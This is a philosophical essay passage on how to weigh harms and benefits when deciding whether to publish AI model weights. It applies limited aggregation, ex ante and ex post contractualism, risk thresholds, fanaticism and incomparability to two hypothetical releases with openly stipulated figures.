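Break-even analysis can also rest on intuition. Sunstein admits that, without any bounds, people might call it little more than "a description or a hunch". Farber points out that officials who already favour a rule will tend to find that the evidence supports it, and asks why their intuitions about value should count for more than a bus driver's. Farber would consider surveying the public about values and a wide group of experts about probabilities.

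The charge is fair for Release A. Dividing $40 million by 2,000 gives $20,000 per victim, but the claim that preventing each wrong is worth more than that is a moral judgement, which the arithmetic does not support. The figure is still useful because it can expose a bad judgement. If the break-even figure were $50 per victim, a developer who published the weights would have to claim that preventing a sexual violation is worth less than $50. If it were $50 million, an opponent would have to claim that preventing one violation is worth as much as saving five lives. At $20,000, thoughtful people will disagree, so the developer has to state its judgement and give its reasons.

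## Whether many small gains or a tiny chance can outweigh a grave harm

The break-even figure for Release A, $20,000 per victim, is the combined savings of 100 users, about $200 each. Some philosophers reject weighing such a total against the harm to one woman, even when they accept all the figures. Release B raises a similar doubt, because its 100 expected deaths a year come from a small chance of a million deaths.

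### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small gains in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Electrical equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, but a great many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left to run. Waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in a half-joking post titled *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would agree.

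Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right only if we could justify it to each person it affects, and people may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. A million viewers don't have a stronger objection than one viewer does, because no single person suffers the total loss.

However, never adding up harms across people goes too far. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that we could not then say that sparing a million people a broken leg matters more than sparing one person two broken legs.

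In Release A, as in the transmitter room, many people each gain a little and a few each lose a great deal. But the developer's choice is harder to justify in one respect, because publishing the weights gives the abusers a tool, while the rescuers would only be leaving Jones where he is.

### Which claims count beside a grave one

Limited aggregation is the view that we should add up some claims but not others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common beliefs. One is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The other is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

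Tomlin (2017) explains Voorhoeve's principle in *On limited aggregation*. Everyone with something at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We discard the irrelevant claims, add up the rest weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

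Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by considering which sacrifices morality lets people refuse to make. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) turns this into a "sacrifice test". A harm to me is relevant to a harm to you only if I am permitted to let yours happen to avoid mine. For example, I am permitted to let a stranger die to avoid losing my legs, but not to avoid a headache.

Suppose you could stop a man from making and sharing sexual pictures of a colleague by giving up $200. Most people would think you had to, if you could easily afford it. On this view, that makes a typical user's $200 irrelevant beside a victim's claim, and even 200,000 such claims together can't outweigh it. If you would have to give up $20,000, you might be permitted to refuse. A typical user of Release A doesn't have that much at stake, but a few may have small businesses that depend on the model,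 and the savings are worth more to people who earn $1,000 a year. Those claims could be relevant, so a developer who accepts this view needs to know how the savings are distributed as well as their total.

The same reasoning counts against the safer versions of Release A. Hosted access still leaves 100 victims and saves each user an average of $75, which is even less relevant than $200. If savings were the only benefit, the developer could not justify offering the model at all. The argument would also rule out ordinary cameras, since some people certainly use them for sexual abuse and most owners get only modest pleasure from them. Someone who applies limited aggregation to Release A has to accept these consequences or explain how the other cases differ.

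### Horton's case for always adding up

The philosopher Joe Horton thinks that no version of limited aggregation can work, and that we should always aggregate. One of his arguments concerns groups whose members have claims of different sizes, as in an example from Tomlin. Suppose you can save either one person from death or ten people from a severe impairment, and that you should save the ten. Now add the same number of people with a mild impairment to each side, and assume that a mild impairment can be weighed against a severe one but not against a death. The people added to the dying person's side then count, because the worst harm on the other side is a severe impairment, while those added to the ten don't count, because they compete with a death. If enough people are added, you should save the dying person's side instead, even though the additions to both sides were identical.

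Horton uses cases of this type to pose a dilemma for limited aggregation. Some versions of the view let a losing group overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. Other versions avoid this, but they can let two losing groups beat two winning groups once each pair merges. Hart defends limited aggregation against this charge in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*.

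Horton's other argument, in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), is about risk. Driving to a pharmacy for aspirin exposes pedestrians to a tiny chance of death, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the trip wrong. But after enough trips, someone will almost certainly have died so that many people could relieve their headaches. Limited aggregation was supposed to forbid that exchange, yet it seems to permit every trip that leads to it. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without any risk. Wu attributes it to principles about how separate choices should fit together, and argues that we have independent reasons to doubt those principles.

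Horton's arguments show that limited aggregation works poorly for long series of decisions that affect mixed groups of people, and decisions about publishing software are usually of that type. But always aggregating also has a problem, because it implies that the rescuers should leave Jones under the equipment until the match ends if the television audience is large enough.

### Gains that prevent grave harms

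Some benefits of open models are large for the people who receive them. Suppose hospitals adapted Release A to sharpen medical scans, and this saved 20 patients a year who would have died under hosted access. These patients have stronger claims than the victims, so the objection about the transmitter room doesn't apply to them. The developer would have to weigh 20 deaths against 2,000 violations. Limited aggregation permits that comparison if the violations are grave enough to be relevant to a death, but it doesn't determine which should prevail.

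The developer can't name the patients or the victims, so it has to describe both groups in the same way. If it treats the harm as a slight risk spread over 100 million people with photographs online, it should treat the medical benefit as a slight improvement in the prospects of everyone who might need a scan. Defenders of open weights sometimes describe a child cured by new research and then describe the harms as probabilities, and their opponents can make the same mistake by describing one victim and treating the benefits as probabilities.

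Not every scientific benefit counts as preventing a grave harm. The work of the 300 research groups in Release B counts only if someone can explain how it would save people and how much of it depends on having the weights. The $40 million in savings doesn't count as saving lives just because a hospital could have spent it on patients, since the users keep the money.

Mixed benefits also raise what Tomlin calls the anchoring problem. Suppose that Release A, besides saving the 20 patients, lets 5,000 disabled people do paid work they could not otherwise do, and that this gain is relevant to a sexual violation but not to a death. If we compare every claim with the strongest one on either side, the workers' claims don't count, because patients on their own side would die. Adding a life-saving use could then weaken the case for publishing. If we instead compare each claim with the strongest one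 *opposing* it, the workers' claims count, but we get the odd result about adding equal numbers to both sides. Tomlin finds neither rule acceptable. It seems better to accept the second rule and its oddities than to ignore people's claims because others on their own side have stronger ones.

### Judging Release B before or after the event

Whether a claim is strong also depends on when we assess it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the disagreement over timing with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

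Frick defends *ex ante* contractualism, which looks at each person's prospects beforehand. Someone who cared only about one child would choose the risky vaccine for that child. This is true of every child, so we can justify the risky vaccine to each of them. *Ex post* contractualism looks at how people actually end up. About 1,000 children will die with the risky vaccine, and each could object that the other vaccine would have cost them the use of a leg rather than their life. On that view, we should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg.

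Release B would expose each of the world's 8.2 billion people to an added risk of death of about 1 in 82 million a year. At $10 million per statistical life, that risk is equivalent to a loss of about 12 cents a year for each person. A user would lose $100 if the model stayed closed. Users therefore have the strongest individual claim, so ex ante contractualism permits the release.

On the ex post view, the strongest claims belong to the million people who would die in the epidemic, whoever they turned out to be. It is reasonable to discount their claims by the epidemic's probability of 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, each discounted claim is worth about $1,000, ten times what a user stands to lose. If only the strongest individual claim matters, Release B must stay closed. The ex ante view gives a different answer because it also discounts claims for the uncertainty about *who* would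 die.

Limited aggregation changes the ex post result. A loss of $100 is plausibly relevant to a claim worth $1,000, so we may add up the claims on each side. The million claims total $1 billion and the users' savings total $5 billion, which favours release.

Curran discusses a case that looks similar but has a different result. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients, or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but in any actual outcome either all 100 million die or none do. Curran argues that the claims of the 100 million are therefore extremely weak ex post as well as ex ante, and that anyone sceptical about aggregation should treat the patients. Curran is right about that choice, but the claims are weak only in comparison with certain deaths, and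 in Release B they are weighed against $100.

The ex post view depends heavily on how the deaths are distributed. Suppose Release B caused its 100 deaths a year by giving bad medical advice to scattered individuals. Each person's risk would still be 1 in 82 million, so the ex ante verdict would not change. But someone would almost certainly die every year, so the ex post view would no longer discount the complaint. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, calls a harm foreseeable when the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one. The scattered deaths would meet that test, unlike the epidemic.

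### Objections to both views, and a compromise

Ex ante contractualism can require sacrificing many people because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Francis imagines a choice between saving one man, Ted, and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so on this view we should save Ted. Frick accepts that the theory sometimes goes too far and adds a separate reason to promote people's well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because a theory contributes little if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

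Ex post contractualism has the opposite fault. If any foreseeable death outweighs every smaller benefit, we would have to give up air travel, because falling debris will eventually hit someone on the ground. The view also makes one person's complaint depend on how many others share it. In another of Francis's examples, Bill has one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and will die if it is drawn. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million broken fingers, and surely we should prevent the broken fingers. But if 99 million people, including Bill, have one ticket each, a death is almost certain, so on the ex post view we should stop the lottery, although nobody's risk is greater than Bill's was when only he had a ticket.

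Francis proposes a compromise. To decide whether a claim is relevant, we should ask how bad the harm would be if it happened. To decide whether that claim makes smaller ones irrelevant, and how much it adds to the total, we should multiply the harm by its probability. A 1 in 82 million risk of death then always counts, but it is too small to make anyone's $100 gain irrelevant. All the claims about Release B are therefore counted, and it passes because the benefits outweigh the harms by five to one.

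Horton objects that any theory of this type lets trivial benefits outweigh deaths as long as nobody knows who will die. Francis replies with the example of seat-back screens on aeroplanes. Making them causes air pollution, and if pollution is proportional to spending, it kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think it is obvious that we should stop making them. It would seem much worse if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Francis says the estimate is very rough, but the screens are a fair comparison with Release B, which has about as many expected deaths and saves a similar amount of money. Someone who would ban B solely because of its 100 expected deaths should either accept a ban on the screens or explain how the two cases differ.

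### Victims who are certain but not yet named

Unlike the epidemic, which is a gamble, Release A will harm about 2,000 people every year, though the developer doesn't know which people. Ex post contractualism therefore gives the victims' claims full strength and forbids releasing the model for gains of $200 per person.

Ex ante contractualism can permit it. With 100 million people equally exposed, each faces a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a victim. At the same price per life, a 1 in 50,000 chance of death is valued at $200, the amount an average user saves. The user therefore has the stronger claim unless being a victim is at least as bad as dying. But exposure is uneven in practice, and an actress whose likeness already circulates in add-on files has a strong claim on either view.

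Rüger's main objection to Frick applies well to the remaining victims. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one behind ordinary glass and 25 behind thicker glass. You must let him fire either at the one, who will die, or at the 25, who will survive with permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage is probably behind thicker glass and so would prefer that you let the villain fire at the ordinary box. Under the ex ante view, you should then let that person die, even though only your knowledge has changed.

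A developer that followed the ex ante view could likewise make its release easier to justify by not finding out who is at risk. Frick's partial answer is that we can justify acting in ignorance only if finding out would be too burdensome. A developer should therefore at least check whom the existing tools target.

Another answer, from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021), is to discount a complaint for real chance but not for our own ignorance. Suppose a man has already saved a colleague's photograph and is waiting for an image editor good enough to undress her. The developer puts her risk at 1 in 50,000 only because it doesn't know about him, so her complaint should have nearly full strength. This seems right in her case, but it gives the developer less guidance, because the developer can rarely tell which risks are of this type.

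The views also differ on what the developer owes people afterwards. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can justify only compensation discounted by the chance of harm. If a fair payment to a victim of Release A were $50,000, everyone exposed would be owed $1 beforehand, and the 2,000 victims would have no further claim. Endörfer calls this callous, which seems right. A developer who relies on ex ante reasoning to justify a release should still set money aside for the people it harms.

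### Expected value and the charge of fanaticism

Someone willing to add up all claims still has to decide how to treat very small probabilities. The standard method is expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability. Critics call this fanatical because any guaranteed good, however large, can lose to a minute chance of something large enough. *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's work, gives the example of choosing where to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria, but expected value favours another that will research positronium, because the research has a minuscule chance of bringing astronomically many happy lives into existence.

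Release B as described isn't a fanatical gamble, since a million deaths is a finite loss and 1 in 10,000 is not a minute chance. It can become one if we suppose that the epidemic, if it happened, would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 10 billion a year. Curran cites a conservative estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 expected lives lost each year, 100 times the original figure. At $10 million per life, the loss is valued at $100 billion, far more than B's $5 billion in savings. The verdict now depends almost entirely on an invented probability. An advocate of openness could reverse it by inventing an equally small chance that open weights would prevent extinction.

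Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or give absurd weight to tiny differences in probability. They must sometimes also reject a ranking of gambles that they know they would accept if they learned more. Perhaps the strangest problem is that their choices can depend on remote events they cannot affect. For example, if total value can count only up to a limit, then whether to take a risk today may depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, because their happiness already counts toward the limit. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view.

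Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to weigh chances against gains has an unattractive feature. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can trade it for a ticket for ten times as many years, with 99.9% of the first ticket's chance of winning, and can keep trading on the same terms. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them, her chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion trillion. On a *reckless* theory, she should make every trade, while on a *timid* theory, she should stop at some point, even though the next trade offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk. A theory can avoid both results only by denying that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

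*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) responds that formal decision theory is optional and breaks when the values are huge. That is a sensible reason to set the theory aside for the 100 trillion future people, whose number outweighs everything else in the calculation, but not for an epidemic that kills a million. Governments compare losses of that size with other costs whenever they prepare for pandemics.

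### Is 1 in 10,000 small enough to ignore?

Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by rounding very small probabilities down to zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at 1 in 10,000, which is the probability in Release B. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it.

A cutoff for ignoring small risks has to apply to a particular period. Release B's risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 3.65 million a day and about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Ten such models would bring the ten-year chance of at least one epidemic to roughly 1 in 100. Someone could also divide the yearly risk among ten pathogens, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and ignore all of them. A developer who may choose how to divide up the risk can get almost any danger below the cutoff.

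The cutoff must not apply to each person's risk either. If 8.2 billion people each had an independent 1 in 82 million chance of dying in a given year, about 100 would die every year, and rounding each person's risk to zero would miss all of those deaths.

People also take ordinary precautions against chances far below Buffon's. According to Francis, Americans suffer roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips, a thousandth of Release B's yearly risk, and people still wear seat belts. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) observes that it is hard to find a view that dismisses small risks to the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also thinks it would be naive to let a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction override everything else.

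A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is therefore too large to ignore, especially for weights nobody can recall. The relevant figure is the total added risk from a policy of publishing such models, for as long as the risk lasts. Counting this risk doesn't by itself rule out Release B, so a developer who wants to publish it needn't pretend the chance is zero.

### What the views imply

The table compares publishing each model with not releasing it at all. It counts only users' savings as benefits unless noted otherwise, and values each death at $10 million where a dollar figure is needed.

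| View | Release A, unfiltered weights | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everything by expected value | Publish only if preventing a violation is worth less than $20,000 | Publish, unless preventing a death is worth more than $50 million |
| Limited aggregation, judged ex post | Do not publish for the savings; life-saving research could count | Publish, if $100 is relevant to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death |
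| Ex ante contractualism without aggregation | Publish if exposure is even; do not if a particular person is almost certain to be a victim | Publish |
| Ex post contractualism without aggregation | Do not publish | Do not publish |
| Francis's compromise | As for expected value if exposure is even; savings become irrelevant if a particular person is almost certain to be a victim | Publish |
| Expected value including future generations | Little change | Depends on a guess about extinction |
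| Ignore chances at or below 1 in 10,000 a year | No change from expected value, since victims are almost certain | Publish, counting the possible epidemic as nothing |

There is more agreement about filtering Release A's training data. The filter costs each user $20 and spares 1,400 people, or about $2,860 in lost savings for each victim spared. Limited aggregation and ex post contractualism favour it because $20 is trivial compared with a violation, and expected value favours it if preventing a violation is worth more than $2,860. But ex ante contractualism without aggregation compares a user's $20 with the reduction in one exposed person's risk, which is only about 1 in 71,000, so the user's claim is stronger unless preventing a violation is worth more than $1.4 million. This threshold is 500 times the one for expected value because 500 times as many people are exposed to the harm as use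 the model. A theory that rejects such a cheap protection because many people share the risk needs the additional concern for well-being that Frick gives it.

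## Choosing when no option is best on every count

Most theories of how to add up claims favour filtering Release A's training data, but they disagree on whether to go further and allow only hosted access. A legislator could compare hosted access with the filtered weights at length and conclude that neither is better. She might then call them equally good and flip a coin, but there is a well-known argument against calling them equally good.

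### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the legislator learns that the filtered weights would save users an extra $100,000 a year, or 50 cents each. With this extra saving, the filtered weights are clearly better than before. But if she couldn't choose when weighing 500 violations against $21 million and the freedom of 200,000 users, another 50 cents each is unlikely to decide it. She would still say that neither option is better.

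If the original options had been equally good, the extra 50 cents would have decided it. When two bags of flour weigh the same, anything heavier than one of them is heavier than the other. In the same way, anything better than the filtered weights would have been better than hosted access. So the two options were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it has a simple form:

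1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Every step of the argument has to compare the options in the same respect, which here is what the legislator owes to everyone the release affects. The argument can also test whether the options are about equal. They are if 50 cents per user would be enough to decide between them, but not if it would take several million dollars.

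### Why neither option seems better

One option may be better even if the legislator can't tell which, but Chang's *Hard Choices* gives cases where ignorance seems impossible. In one, a diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so she isn't missing any fact. The legislator isn't missing any figures about Release A either, because they are stipulated. But she has no special authority over how much a violation matters, and she may be mistaken about it.

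Joseph Raz thinks such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are on a par, which means the difference between them has a size but doesn't favour either one. The sorbet and the pie taste very different, unlike two scoops from the same tub, but neither is tastier. Parity is most plausible when two options are in the same general range of value but are good in very different ways.

Chang argues in small steps that the two options are comparable. A hosted version of Release A with 100 victims that saved users almost nothing would clearly be worse than the filtered weights, so those two can be compared. Suppose the savings then rise a little at a time until they reach $15 million. According to Chang, such a small change in one respect can't turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so they must still be comparable at the end. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument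 exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can exploit the vagueness of "heap" to "prove" that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains one removes.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds Chang's description of parity obscure. Chang compares parity to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size but no direction. Carlson replies that one city can't have more distance than another, whereas one option is supposed to have more value than another. He defines parity using only "better than". Roughly, two options are on a par when neither is better and some third option is better than one of them but only just fails to be better than the other. This makes parity less mysterious, though Carlson doesn't argue that it ever occurs.

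John Broome uses vagueness to explain why hard choices seem to have no answer. Just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, "better" may have borderline cases. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. As Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) explain in *The case for comparability*, he relied on the principle that if y is not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. They test this principle on "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The bronze without the crown is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so the crown must be part of it. But the same reasoning implies that the bronze *with* the crown is heavier than the statue,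 so the crown must not be part of it. The principle therefore fails, although Broome's explanation of hard choices may still be right.

Dorr and colleagues think that whenever two things can be assessed for goodness, either one is better or they are equally good. Part of their evidence is that when people are told Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they infer that Kyle's is better. This wouldn't follow if some papers couldn't be ranked against each other.

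They also argue that a good thing must be better than one that isn't good. Suppose the improved filtered weights are a good policy and the original ones just miss being good. If hosted access is a good policy, it is better than the original weights. If it isn't, the improved weights are better than hosted access. Either way, hosted access is ranked against one of them, but the small-improvement argument requires it to be unranked against both. The same problem arises at the line between good and very good policies, or at any other such line.

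In their view, people who say that neither option is better usually mean that neither is *definitely* better. People also use the word "equal" loosely. If a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one more class taught by either candidate would have made that candidate's CV better than the other's.

*Consequences of comparability* (2021) concludes that there is almost always one thing we ought to do. Its argument about language is strong, but a best option that nobody can identify is little help to a legislator. The dispute matters more for what she can honestly say after she chooses. She can say that there was no right answer to miss if the options were on a par, incomparable or a borderline case, but if there is always an answer, she should admit that she may have chosen the worse option.

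### Dropping options and looking for better ones

Whichever explanation is right, an option can be eliminated without deciding how much each count matters if another option is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. For example, suppose the host screened nothing, so that hosted access to Release A led to 700 victims and still saved users only $15 million. Releasing the filtered weights would lead to fewer victims, larger savings and more private use, so nobody would have a reason to choose unscreened hosted access. None of Release A's three actual options can be eliminated this way.

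The rule has to say "at least as good" because "not worse" is too weak when options can be unranked. Suppose that the harm to 600 people from fake images that stay private is unranked against the harm to 60 people from fake images that spread widely. Suppose also that the freedom for anyone to run a model is unranked against the freedom for vetted users to modify it. Small improvements don't change either judgement.

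| Option | Victims | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590, images stay private | Vetted users may modify the model |
| 2 | 600, images stay private | Anyone may run it, with a few extra permitted uses |
| 3 | 59, images spread widely | Anyone may run it |
| 4 | 60, images spread widely | Vetted users may modify it, with a few extra permitted uses |

Option 1 has fewer victims than option 2, and its licence is not worse. Option 2 has a better licence than option 3, and its harm is not worse. The weaker rule ranks option 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1. The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the rule because it produces circular rankings like this one, and points out that several influential arguments in ethics depend on the rule.

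Looking for new options can help more than refining the weight given to each harm and benefit. Suppose the developer could offer downloads only to vetted users under contract, and that this would lead to 250 victims and save users $33 million. Compared with releasing the filtered open weights, this would mean 350 fewer victims and $3 million less in savings, or about $8,600 per victim avoided. Moving to hosted access would cost far more per victim avoided, and vetted users could still use the model privately. The advantage would disappear if somebody leaked the model weights, so the developer would have to estimate how likely a leak was.

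### A range of weights for Release A

The developer can compare the remaining options without deciding exactly how much weight to give a violation, by working out which option is best at each possible weight.

The filter costs users about $2,900 for each person it spares. Moving from the filter to hosted access spares another 500 people for $21 million, or $42,000 each. Withholding the model spares the last 100 for $15 million, or $150,000 each.

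| Value of preventing one violation | Best option before counting private use |
|---|---|
| Below about $2,900 | Unfiltered open weights |
| About $2,900 to $42,000 | Filtered open weights |
| $42,000 to $150,000 | Hosted access |
| Above $150,000 | No release |

People can therefore agree on the filtered weights even if one values preventing a violation at $5,000 and another at $40,000. At $20,000, releasing the unfiltered weights is worth the same as releasing nothing, and releasing the filtered weights is worth $24 million more than either.

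The options need to be compared at the same price for preventing a violation. The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested giving each option a range of values and calling one better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that this rule breaks basic principles of comparison, and Release A shows how it can mislead. If the price is between $5,000 and $40,000, the filtered weights have a net value of between $12 million and $33 million. The unfiltered weights range from a loss of $40 million to a gain of $30 million, and hosted access ranges from $11 million to $14.5 million. Both ranges overlap that of the filtered weights, so under Gert's rule the filtered weights are not better than either alternative. But they are better than both at every price between $5,000 and $40,000. The ranges overlap only when the options are compared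 at different prices.

### Private use and the invented figures

Counting the value of private use makes hosted access less attractive, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two sets of open weights, since both allow it. If the freedom to run and modify the model is worth $10 million a year, moving from filtered weights to hosted access costs $31 million in all, or $62,000 for each person spared.

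If the freedom to use the model privately is worth more than $54 million a year, hosted access is never the best option. That is $270 per user, more than the $200 that the average user of the unfiltered weights saves. If private use is worth that much, the filtered weights are best until preventing a violation is worth more than $150,000. Above that value, even hosted access does more harm than good, because it saves users only $150,000 for each of its 100 victims. Someone who values both private use and protection very highly should therefore choose between publishing the filtered weights and releasing nothing.

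A legislator who dislikes putting a price on liberty can instead work out how much it would have to be worth to justify a given option. If she values preventing a violation at $100,000, she should prefer the filtered weights to hosted access only if she thinks the freedom is worth at least $29 million a year.

These results depend on assumed figures, some more than others. Real filters may work much less well than the one in the example. If the filter left 1,500 victims instead of 600, the filtered weights would be best only between $8,000 and $15,000. But even ignoring private use, they would still be best in some range unless the filter prevented fewer than about 300 of the 2,000 cases.

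The upper limit of $42,000 is more sensitive to the estimates. If hosted access saved users $30 million instead of $15 million, the limit would fall to $12,000. If poor screening raised the number of victims under hosted access from 100 to 400, hosted access would never be the best option. Releasing the filtered weights would then be best up to $60,000, and releasing nothing would be best above that. For a real model, it would be more useful to study how much users would lose under hosted access, and how well the host would screen requests, than to keep refining the price of a violation.

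### Scoring and outranking

Officials who don't want to value harms and benefits in dollars often use multi-criteria scoring. They score each option from 0 to 100 on each count, multiply each score by that count's weight and add up the results. Suppose they give half the weight to protecting people from intimate imagery and a quarter each to savings and private use. On each count, the best of the three options gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

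| Option for Release A | Protection (50%) | Savings (25%) | Private use (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Open weights, filtered training data | 74 | 84 | 100 | 83 |
| Hosted access only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The filtered weights win easily, but the method still puts a price on violations. It gives 50 points to a difference of 1,900 victims and 25 points to a difference of $25 million, which works out to about $26,000 per victim.

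That hidden price changes with the scale. Suppose someone adds a fourth option that nobody would choose, a version of the model tuned to produce nudes, with the same savings and private use but 20,000 victims. It scores 0 for protection, and the gap between 2,000 victims and 600 shrinks to 7 points. The unfiltered weights now beat the filtered weights by 95.2 to 94.7, though neither option has changed. The 50 points now cover a difference of 19,900 victims, so the hidden price has fallen to about $2,500.

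To prevent this, officials should fix the scale before they list the options, and set the weights by asking about specific changes, such as "How much of the users' savings would you give up to spare 1,400 people?" Asking whether dignity is twice as important as money doesn't help, because the answer has no meaning unless the question specifies how much of each.

Double counting can also distort the result. Suppose officials replace savings with five criteria (lower costs, adoption, productivity, competitiveness and growth) and count every criterion equally. If all five rise and fall with savings, the unfiltered weights gain 16 points on each, or 80 in total, more than the 74 they lose on protection. An opponent of the release could do the same by listing victims, complaints and removal requests separately.

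Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of adding up scores. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough criteria and is not so much worse on any one criterion as to be vetoed. For Release A, the rule might require an option to be at least as good on two of the three criteria and to have no more than 1,000 extra victims.

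The unfiltered weights do at least as well as each of the other two options on savings and private use, so they would outrank both without the veto. But they lead to 1,400 more victims than the filtered weights and 1,900 more than hosted access, and both differences exceed the veto limit. The filtered weights outrank the unfiltered ones on protection and private use. They also outrank hosted access on savings and private use, because their 500 extra victims are within the limit. If the limit were 400, neither the filtered weights nor hosted access would outrank the other.

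A veto suits people who think no amount of savings can make up for a large enough number of violations. It also leaves some options unranked where a total score would rank them. But someone has to choose between a limit of 1,000 and one of 400, and in this example that choice determines the answer. Counting criteria ignores how large the differences are, so in its simplest form the method treats an advantage of $1 like one of $21 million. As with majority voting, it can also produce a circle in which each option outranks the next.

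### Settling a choice between unranked options

If the legislator has done all this and still can't rank the filtered weights and hosted access, whether she can justify choosing either depends on the standard she uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two. Optimisation requires an option that is at least as good as every other, which rules out both. What the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation requires only that no other option be better, so she could justify choosing either one.

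Chang holds that reason can guide a choice between options on a par, but not between incomparable options. If two options can't be compared, "not worse" means only that the comparison failed. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that people can justify choosing between incomparable options on grounds that someone who bases choices on comparisons can accept. Hsieh's view is more workable for public decisions, because a legislature that puts off deciding about Release A has in effect chosen whatever the law already allows, and it should be able to defend that choice too.

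Raz suggests that wanting an option can make choosing it rational. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, someone who wants the pear has a reason to take it. Chang objects that if the desire was relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and using it again counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in changes the question.

This objection applies well to a company that says its options were too close to call and so it chose the more profitable one. If the profit was relevant to what the company owed the people affected, it should already have counted it. If the profit wasn't relevant, the company has stopped asking what it owed them. The objection also applies to using the fact that nobody can recall published weights as a tie-breaker. That fact is a good reason for caution, but the company should count it in the comparison from the start and not count it again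 to break a tie.

Chang's own answer is that when the reasons we are given leave two options on a par, we can commit to some feature of one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy may commit herself to intellectual excitement, which gives her more reason to become a philosopher. Or she may drift into law because it is the easiest path, which is also rational but doesn't express who she is.

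A developer could likewise commit itself to private experimentation and publish the filtered weights. This account describes well how organisations acquire a character, and the commitment gives the company a reason to support the people who modify its models. But the philosopher is choosing her own life, while most of the harm from the developer's choice falls on other people. Its commitment gives the 600 victims no reason to accept what happens to them. If the options really are on a par, the developer's choice is permissible, but its commitment does not weaken the victims' claims.

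The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a further puzzle about choices that involve chance. Suppose a legislature must choose between two bills before an election that either party is equally likely to win. The first bill leads to filtered weights if one party wins and hosted access if the other does, and saves an extra $100,000 either way. The second leads to the reverse, without the extra savings. The first bill is certain to produce an improved version of one of the two policies. But whichever party wins, the first bill's result is no better than the second's, because $100,000 is too little to make either policy better than the other. Hare would choose the first bill, but philosophers still disagree about whether that choice is required.

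### How a series of choices can leave everyone worse off

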